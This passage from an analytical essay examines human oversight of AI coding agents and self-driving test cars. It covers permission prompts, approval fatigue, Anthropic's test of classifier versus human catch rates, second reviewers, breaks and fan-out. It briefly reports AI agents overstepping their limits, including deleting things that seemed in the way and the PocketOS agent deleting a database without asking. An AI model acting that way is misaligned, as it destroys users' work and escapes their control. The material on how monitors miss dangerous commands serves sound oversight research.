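People given only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Adding information produced most of the improvement. Rearranging that information around the consequence seemed to reduce approvals further, but after statistical adjustment the reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With each of the two fullest prompts, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

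These results probably overstate how well reviewers would do on the job. The volunteers knew their task was to judge requests, they had only 12 to review, and half of those were unsafe. Dangers are harder to catch when they are rare, and a working engineer will see far fewer dangerous requests than these volunteers did.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, the form that gives the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traced 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. One such prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever the script contains. A better prompt would at least show whether the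 user can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends.

### Approval fatigue

Even a clear prompt does little if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%.

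A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Asking people or testing them gives better evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so warning people about the danger may not be enough. The survey can't show why, but perhaps heavier users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

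The number of prompts makes careless approval understandable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from prompts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision time for the best prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, 200 decisions would take nearly two hours. Many people avoid the prompts instead. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

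Managers should be careful about reading repeated approval as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a company treats each approval as evidence that its staff want fewer checks, it may remove a safeguard because they were too busy to use it.

### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study measuring what this kind of approval catches, as it announced that it would make "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks the agent's commands in place of the user, sorting them into safe and dangerous.

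Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results did not change with session length.

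The decline fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how many prompts came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, people who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often. Even staff who stayed as fresh as they were at the start of a session would approve about five of every six dangerous commands. With prompts like these, breaks and shorter sessions can therefore raise the share caught from 5% to no more than 17%.

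The study doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every dangerous command. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work, so it probably didn't reach 89% by refusing indiscriminately.

### What the person adds

A company might keep the human approver as well as the classifier, hoping each would catch what the other missed. Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate of how much this would help. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

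| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 dangerous commands, or 11.0%. The person and the classifier both missed 110, or 10.4%. Adding the person therefore prevented about one more in every 175.

If the two made their mistakes independently, the share that both missed would be the product of their miss rates:

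(910 ÷ 1,053) × (116 ÷ 1,053) = 9.5%

They did slightly worse than that because their mistakes overlapped. People stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If they had done equally well on both, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both the person and the classifier. A backup is most useful for catching what the first check misses, but the classifier would have blocked most of the commands that people stopped here.

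Because six is a small number, the testers' true catch rate on the classifier's misses could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which would put the combined miss rate between about 9.8% and 10.8%. The person's contribution is small across that whole range. A company that assumes its engineers will catch nine in ten of the commands the classifier misses would expect to miss 1.1% of dangerous commands overall, but the study suggests it would miss more than nine times as many.

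There are better reasons to treat the 10.4% with caution. The testers were working in somebody else's codebase, where a mistake would not affect them, and people may look harder at a command that could delete their own work. The figure is also calculated from separate tests of the person and the classifier on the same commands. Anthropic never placed one behind the other, and a real combination could do better or worse. An engineer who sees only the few commands that a classifier finds doubtful might read them more carefully, while one who knows that a classifier has already passed a command might not read it at all.

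Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous. Its other main comparison used real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads.

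The study's main result would hold even if the study were considerably biased, because the testers would still have missed more than half of the commands if their catch rate had been three times higher. The study does not show that a careful expert reviewing one important change would do as badly.

### What the classifier gets wrong

The classifier has a weakness that a person may be able to cover. In the earlier tests, Anthropic ran it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way. It missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%, which is consistent with the 11% in the later study.

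In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which other automatic systems also missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

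A user may not recognize a dangerous command among 50 harmless ones, but she knows what she meant to do. If asked in words she understands, she can say whether she wanted the shared history overwritten. This suggests leaving the search for dangerous commands mainly to software and asking people about their intentions.

### What to ask people instead

Before a larger task, Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan appears once and describes in ordinary language the steps the agent would take, so the user can compare it with what she wanted without understanding each command.

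The gap shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more dangers, because most rejections may have nothing to do with safety. A user might reject a plan because she prefers another approach or forgot to mention a requirement. Nobody in Anthropic's study saw a dangerous plan, so there is no catch rate to compare with the 13.6%.

Approving a plan also does not protect against what the agent does outside it. The PocketOS agent decided on the deletion in the middle of a routine task, and a plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. A company that has its people approve plans instead of individual prompts still needs an automatic check on each action, and ideally a way to undo it.

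*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to divide the work. Software first blocks actions that are never acceptable, then approves those that carry little risk, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it would do. For example, an agent could read files without asking, or edit code under version control, where the user can restore an earlier version. It could never send passwords to an outside address, and a person would decide whether it could change a live customer database. The person has more time to review each action when fewer are left for them to decide.

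Both of Anthropic's accounts recommend human review for high-stakes work. The earlier one says that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. The August announcement advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice concerns a few important changes, so it does not contradict the study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands while answering a stream of routine prompts.

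In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, even people with the clearest prompt and nothing else to do approved 24% of the unsafe requests. A company that sends its most dangerous changes to a single reviewer should expect that person to approve some unsafe ones, and keep the delays and backups that let it recover from mistakes.

Claude Code also hands control back to the user when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Dangerous commands should be more common in such a session than in ordinary work, and the user has good reason to suspect something is wrong. The vigilance experiments suggest that she should be more alert than the testers were. But Anthropic measured people only on the ordinary stream of prompts, so their catch rate after a handover is unknown.

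## One operator or two

If one reviewer sometimes approves dangerous actions, an organization can add a second. Uber had a second person in every self-driving test car until about five months before the Tempe crash, when it decided that one operator could do both jobs. It put the second person back after the crash. A second person helps less if each of the two watches less carefully than they would alone, as people did in several experiments.

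### How Uber removed the second person

When Rafaela Vasquez started at Uber in the summer of 2017, the company required two people in any car that was driving itself. The one behind the wheel watched the road and stood ready to take over. The other sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and logging unusual events. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a supporting document from the crash investigation, this "co-pilot" also called out road signs, helped with navigation, pointed out when the car drove oddly and kept in touch with the base.

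In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that simplified logging, and it said the driver could now do the logging too. Uber described the change as an operational decision that let it run more test cars, since twenty people could now staff twenty cars instead of ten. Vasquez began working alone on October 25.

The NTSB objected to Uber's decision to remove the second operator for three reasons. A second person could have spotted a hazard and acted to prevent a crash, so Uber had removed a layer of protection. The second operator's presence also reminded the driver of the job at hand. Finally, the remaining operator had more work, some of which required looking away from the road at the tablet. The board considered the decision especially serious because Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic braking and rarely checked on the operators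 who now worked alone.

The extra work probably played no part in the crash, since Vasquez had last touched the tablet 19 minutes earlier. A passenger's warning might have come too late to prevent the collision. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after impact, so she took about 1.7 seconds to react. Full braking could have stopped the car in time only if it began at least about 1.3 seconds before impact, so at the same reaction speed she would have had to hear a shout about three seconds before impact. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, which left a passenger less than a second to recognize the danger and call out. A later shout could still have made the collision less severe.

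The loss of a colleague's reminders looks more important. A colleague in the next seat could have noticed the phone at any point in the drive and told Vasquez to put it away. Few people would stream a television show beside a coworker who might report them, but whether Vasquez would have is a guess, and two coworkers can also agree to ignore a rule.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people, called "mission specialists", in every car. The person in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The person in the passenger seat logged events and served as a second lookout. Both had trained to communicate with each other. The NTSB concluded that the second person, together with a new camera system that monitored the driver's attention, "begins to address" the oversight failures behind the crash.

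SAE International, which sets technical standards for the car industry, recommends much the same division of work. Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* reports that its guidelines call for two people in each test car, so that they can share the workload and keep each other attentive. One can watch the road while the other enters data. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) does not cover remote test drivers, such as a second person in a remote office, because too little was known about remote testing to offer even preliminary guidance.

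### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose one operator, working alone, misses 30% of dangerous failures. If a second operator also misses 30%, and her misses are unrelated to his, they both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, of the failures. Adding her cuts the misses by more than two-thirds.

But each may relax because the other is there. If both now miss 45%, the pair misses 45% of 45%, about 20%. That is still better than one careful operator, though the improvement is less than half of what the company expected. In general, if someone working alone misses a share m and each member of a pair misses a share q, the pair does better only when

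q² < m, or equivalently q < √m

When m is 30%, its square root is about 55%. If each operator in a pair misses that share, the pair does no better than one operator working alone.

When operators are very good, a small lapse in attention can cancel the benefit of adding a second one. If each operator misses 30% of problems when working alone, their individual catch rates can fall from 70% to 45% before the pair does no better than one operator alone. If each misses only 1%, a fall from 99% to 90% cancels the advantage.

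This calculation also assumes that the two people miss different things. Suppose one danger in ten is invisible to both, perhaps because their shared screen doesn't display it. The table shows what happens if each person's overall miss rate stays the same but includes that tenth.

| Each person misses | Pair misses, if their errors are unrelated | Pair misses, if one danger in ten is invisible to both |
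|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| 45% | 20.3% | 23.6% |
| 55% | 30.3% | 32.5% |

Even two careful operators now miss 14.4%, and they could not get below 10% however hard they tried. A company with this problem should improve the display before it hires anyone. In the invoice example from the previous section, an agent asked for approval to send an auditor a file with an innocent name, and ten people reading that prompt would have had the same evidence as one.

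A second approver would help little with routine permission prompts. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands they were shown. Two such people whose errors were unrelated would still miss about 75%. If each became half as likely to catch a command because someone else was also checking, the pair would do no better than one person checking alone.

### What happened when researchers added a partner

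Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task because they are doing it with others. Psychologists have seen it in people pulling a rope or clapping, and several teams have looked for it in people who monitor machines.

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second crew member would reduce automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. On four simulated flights, they tracked a moving target with a joystick, reported their position and responded when gauges entered a red zone. A computer aid announced most events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six. On six other occasions, it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments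 were always right.

In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If partners had missed the unannounced events independently, pairs should have missed over one event fewer than people working alone. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a difference of that size, but not necessarily a smaller one.

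Another experiment in the same report suggests an explanation. People who worked alone with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it did not announce, while people without any aid missed only 0.2 of them. So the events were easy to see, and most misses seem to have come from relying on the aid to announce them. A co-pilot who relies on the same aid is likely to miss the same events.

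Having the co-pilot solve multiplication problems may have made a second person look less useful than they could be. But Uber's passenger also had other work and did not have the controls.

Unlike Skitka's team, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how hard each person was trying. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), they counted how often people checked an automatic system's diagnoses. Thirty-six people spent 48 minutes in a simulated control room for a chemical plant while also doing two other tasks. The system made 144 diagnoses, and participants could verify each by opening two sets of raw data. Some believed they were solely responsible, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

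| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 22% |
| Each person with a partner | 85 | 41% |
| The two partners combined | 125 | 13% |

People with a partner each checked about a quarter fewer diagnoses than people working alone. Together, the two partners still covered more than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there were too few participants to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Pairs were clearly ahead only for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone began to check more, and the pairs' lead nearly disappeared.

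The automatic system in that experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment could test whether people checked but not how many failures they would have caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested both in two further experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined team did no better than one person. But participants who expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

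A company can use that result cheaply by recording which problems each operator catches and telling the operators. The result may also explain how a passenger could help in a test car. The laboratory partners could not watch each other work, whereas a passenger can see whether the driver is looking at the road. However, no experiment described here tested whether this helps, and most of the participants were students. Skitka mentions a separate flight simulation in which professional pilots worked in crews of two and still showed automation bias. It included no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

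### When two people did find more

The evidence is more favorable when people inspect the same thing separately, one after the other. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search 320 blurry images for a letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them. The task was modeled on breast cancer screening. Participants had no time limit, but a colored frame warned them when they were slow.

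In the first of two experiments, team members could not see each other's findings. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and teams of two found 71%. Two independent searches by people working alone would together have found about 64%. The teams did slightly better because each member found somewhat more than the people working alone, although those differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Team members showed no sign of loafing. The teams also marked more harmless spots by mistake, an average of 3.0 over the whole set compared with 1.6 for individuals.

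In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that she believed her partner had made. Cymek had scripted them to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then to stop, as if a reliable colleague had tired. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Yet in the last quarter, when the marks disappeared, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and the teams still found 67% of the targets.

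Showing people a colleague's answer seems to change how hard they look, but it didn't badly harm the result here. It may matter more when people are busy. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people did three tasks at once, and second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less themselves. She also notes research suggesting that people may loaf when their partner is a robot, so pairing a person with an automatic classifier calls for caution.

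### Deciding before conferring

Hospitals have long used second checkers. For high-risk drugs, many require one nurse to check a dose that another has prepared. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* defines an independent check as one in which two people check separately, without knowing each other's results. In its example, a pharmacist calculates and prepares a dose of chemotherapy, and a nurse then recalculates it from the original order.

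Few checks work like that in practice. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behavior influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A company therefore can't tell from signatures alone whether its double checks are working.

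*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the check had become largely a formality. Staff were short of time and repeatedly checked familiar drugs for familiar patients. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably right nearly every time, which makes the habit easy to form.

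Researchers still don't know how much even a proper second check helps on a hospital ward. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm compared with single ones. Most of the studies it compared had not established whether the checks were independent, so they could not test the method fairly. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, similarly say that people in high-hazard industries trust two-person checks without much evidence.

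McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

Two people can easily review an AI agent's proposed changes independently. Each reviewer sees the user's original request and the proposed change, but the software hides the other reviewer's decision until both have recorded their own. They then discuss any disagreement. A moving car doesn't allow time for this, so a passenger who sees a pedestrian should shout immediately.

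### Giving the second person a different job

After the crash, Uber gave the two people different main tasks, which did more than keep the driver away from the tablet. According to Cymek, people are more prone to loaf when their contribution merely duplicates someone else's, and the driver now had a job that nobody else in the car could do.

The passenger's job was less clear. She had to log events and also watch the road, and she could not do both at once. If a passenger spends half her time looking at the tablet, she will miss about half of the sudden hazards, however alert she is. A company should not count her as a second full-time lookout, but she may still be worth her wages if she keeps the driver's work simple and notices when his attention wanders.

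People who supervise AI agents can divide the work too. One reviewer could check whether a database change does what the user requested, while another checks only what it would destroy and whether the backups work. They would be less likely to miss the same problem than two people reading the same summary. But each aspect of the change then gets only one reviewer, so a company that wants protection against an ordinary lapse of attention needs some overlap.

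### A second reviewer for what nobody can undo

Having two people review everything would be slow and would block much more harmless work. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval prompts, people shown the clearest prompt approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of harmless ones. If two such reviewers made unrelated errors and either could refuse a request, they would approve about 6% of the unsafe requests but only 74% of the harmless ones, and somebody would then have to sort out the refusals.

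A second reviewer is easier to justify for an action that nobody can reverse. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, ten of them irreversible. At 33 seconds each, the median time people took with that prompt, a second review of every action would take about nine hours. Reviewing only the ten irreversible ones would take less than six minutes, so the reviewer could spend far longer on each. This works only if software reliably recognizes those ten and holds them for review. Two reviewers would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted it without asking anyone.

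The little evidence on selective checking comes from hospitals. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborns. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how willingly staff reported errors or whether past errors had led them to add the checks.

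### Before removing the second person

Uber's tablet took over the logging part of the second operator's job. A company considering removing its second operator should list everything else that person does, including tasks missing from the job description, and show who or what will do each one afterward. In a test car, one of those tasks is noticing that the driver has picked up a phone.

A good safety record achieved with two operators is weak evidence that one is enough. The company would learn more by recording each time the second operator noticed a danger first or had to prompt the driver. It could also stage the same hazards for pairs and for single operators. Ten successful runs around a test track would prove very little, because the company would need roughly 160 hazards for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of telling a 9% miss rate from a 20% one.

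For an AI agent's changes, two independent reviewers provide useful evidence through their ordinary work. Suppose that over several months each flags 28 changes that turn out to be dangerous, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer has then caught eight that the first approved, all of which would have gone ahead without her. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many there were in total:

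28 × 28 ÷ 20 ≈ 39

The two reviewers flagged 36 between them, so they probably both missed about three more. This estimate assumes their errors are unrelated. If they tend to miss the same things, the true number is higher. A company that finds no disagreements should check whether the second reviewer is just copying the first.

The risk of switching to one operator also depends on what the company does with the people it frees. Suppose that ten cars with two operators each encounter 100 dangerous failures in a year. Careful pairs, in which each operator misses 30% of failures, would miss 9 of them together, and pairs who had slackened to missing 45% each would miss about 20. If the same twenty people worked alone in twenty cars, they would encounter 200 failures and, at a 30% miss rate, miss 60. Even if the second operators had contributed nothing, doubling the fleet would double the missed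 failures from 30 to 60. If the company kept its total test miles the same, the number would stay at 30.

Some of these drawbacks may be acceptable if another safeguard replaces the second person. Uber, for example, could have had the Volvo's automatic braking working before it sent operators out alone. A company should run the new safeguard while the second person is still in the car, and decide beforehand how many missed hazards would be reason to keep that person.

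## Shifts, breaks and how many agents one person can watch

When Uber put a second person back in its test cars, it also cut the time anyone could spend in the driver's seat. Shorter hours help an operator who starts out attentive and then tires, but they do little for one who stops watching a few minutes into the drive, as Vasquez did. For people who supervise many AI agents, the number of requests they must answer may matter more than the length of their shift.

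### Uber's hours before and after the crash

The earlier limits come from the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. Uber had adopted the later ones by the time it resumed testing.

| | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Longest driving time | 10 hours, after 8 hours off duty | 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift |
| Required break | 20 to 40 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving | After 2 hours |
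| Recommended break | Up to 20 minutes every 2.5 hours | None beyond the required one |
| Fatigue policy | None, apart from a memo telling supervisors to let tired operators go home | A formal policy, with training |

Vasquez's regular shift ran from 4:00 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., four days a week, with one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks. If the breaks were evenly spaced, each stretch of work would have lasted nearly two and a half hours, though operators spent some of that time in briefings and inspections.

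The new limits made a test car more expensive to run. Previously, one operator could keep a car on the road for ten hours. Under the new rules, at least three people must take turns in the driver's seat over those ten hours, and two must be in the car throughout. If the two trade seats, the driver gets a change of task but not a rest, because the passenger is working too.

Neither set of rules would have given Vasquez a break before the crash. The NTSB found that she had been driving for about 45 minutes, including time inside Uber's terminal. Her next required break was 3 hours and 45 minutes away, and under the new rules it would have been 75 minutes away. Her 26.5-second look away from the road came about 15 minutes into the public-road drive. By then she had spent 152 hours in self-driving mode since joining Uber. If she had learned during those hours that she rarely needed to intervene,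 a 20-minute break would not have changed that expectation.

Hour limits are popular partly because they are easy to check on a timesheet, but a timesheet can't show whether an operator watched the road before her break. Similarly, the industry's standard for road tests covers workload management, but *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) calls it "a bit light" on measuring whether the driver actually reduces the risk.

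### What a break restores

In the original vigilance experiments, a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in detection. A break can therefore restore an operator's attention, at least in the laboratory. But the decline starts again with the next watch, and most of it happens within about half an hour, so an operator who works for two hours at a time spends most of that time with reduced attention.

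Companies that run driverless vehicles set very different schedules for the remote staff who help the vehicles out of confusing situations. Several described their schedules in 2026 letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, assigns its staff 12-hour shifts and requires them to leave their workstations during lunch and other breaks. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. At Tesla, a typical shift has 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. Waymo runs nine-hour shifts and encourages people to log out whenever they feel tired. None of the four gave data on how its schedule affects the mistakes its staff make or catch.

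To see how much the length of a watch could matter, suppose an operator catches 80% of failures at the start, her catch rate falls steadily to 60% over the first half hour and stays there, and every break restores it to 80%.

| Longest watch | Who uses this limit | Average share of failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 hours | Uber before the crash | 61.1% |
| 2 hours | Uber after the crash | 62.5% |
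| 75 minutes | May Mobility's remote staff | 64.0% |
| 30 minutes | None of these companies | 70.0% |

Uber's new rule would gain her 1.4 percentage points, while half-hour watches would gain her nearly nine. Real operators won't follow this curve exactly, and a 10-minute break may not restore as much as a half-hour one. May Mobility's staff also answer requests, so they may not show the same decline as someone who only watches a road. The example also leaves out tiredness, which is the better argument for Uber's four-hour limit. Someone who has driven for nine hours and is still on the road at 2 a.m. may struggle to stay awake, whatever her break schedule.

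Half-hour watches don't have to double the payroll if operators have other useful work between watches. Handovers are a harder problem, because operators can't come in early before every watch, as Bainbridge's plant operators did before their shifts. Work that arrives as separate requests is easier to hand over. When a member of Waymo's remote staff logs out, the software sends the next request to someone else, who doesn't need to know what the first person was doing.

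Permission prompts can work the same way, but elapsed time may be the wrong basis for scheduling breaks. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision time for the barest prompt was 16 seconds, and at that rate a person gets through 50 prompts in under 14 minutes. At three minutes each, 50 prompts take two and a half hours. A company could try both a time limit and a limit on the number of decisions, and see which better predicts when people miss dangerous commands.

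### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can operate "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance, NT, is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort, IE, is roughly how long a person needs to deal with it each time, including the time spent working out what is going on. One robot then takes up IE ÷ (IE + NT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

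fan-out = (IE + NT) ÷ IE

An AI agent that works for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help takes a tenth of its supervisor's time, so she can handle ten such agents. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes the same idea in terms of a robot's activity time and interaction time.

The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time. In practice, two may need help at once, and one has to wait. The formula also works best when interaction effort stays the same as the team grows, but Olsen and Goodrich expect it to rise because the supervisor has to remember what each robot was doing. They add that extra robots are useless once the task has no work for them, such as a third robot sent after two targets.

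How many agents one person can watch also depends on how well she judges when they need attention. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes, an operator who checks it after five wastes her time, and one who waits 20 may leave it idle for ten. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. A company that calculates fan-out from its agents' abilities alone should treat the result as an upper limit.

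Choosing a neglect tolerance is especially difficult when safety is at stake. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can move quickly toward its target and still be heading into a dead end. An AI agent can likewise complete step after step of a task it has misinterpreted. If it doesn't reliably ask for help when it needs it, its supervisor has to check on it before the mistake does harm. Neglect tolerance then depends on how long a failure can safely go unnoticed, even if failures are rare.

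A self-driving test car might go months without a dangerous failure, but on Mill Avenue an attentive driver had only about two seconds to react once the road straightened. Such a car needs constant watching, so one person can watch at most one. One person can sometimes oversee far more software agents. With a 48-hour delay on deletions, like the one Railway now applies, a reviewer who needs three minutes to check each agent's deletions could cover 320 agents in two eight-hour working days. Without the delay, she would have to watch each agent as it worked.

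### Waymo's 70 remote staff

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one person for every three vehicles but have since loosened that rule. Waymo would need about 1,000 people on duty to meet the earlier standard.

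Waymo's staff don't watch the cars, so its staffing ratio doesn't show that one person can watch 43 of them. When a car needs help, such as with getting around an obstacle, it sends a request, and the software assigns it to someone who is free and trained to handle it. The exchange usually lasts seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo does not rely on its staff to prevent collisions, which was Vasquez's job.

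Human Progress takes the ratio of one person to 43 cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. That may well be true, but the ratio would also allow frequent requests for help. If each request took ten seconds to answer and the staff were busy 60% of the time, one person could answer 216 an hour, or about five from each car.

Waymo's other figures set a tighter limit. With seventy people on duty around the clock, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the staff only answered questions from the cars, they could spend an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each ride. Some of them also deal with collisions and the police, so the real average must be lower.

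An outsider can't calculate the workload properly without knowing how often the cars ask for help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose this, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argues that its number would mean little, because its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. That is a reason to publish both how many questions the cars ask and how many answers they use. Wrong answers matter too. In one case from the same report, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

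### Too much to review and too little to do

At software companies, the work is growing faster than the staff who check it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The technology chief measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted into a program. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month.

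Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, because the company also had more developers submitting them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

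The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

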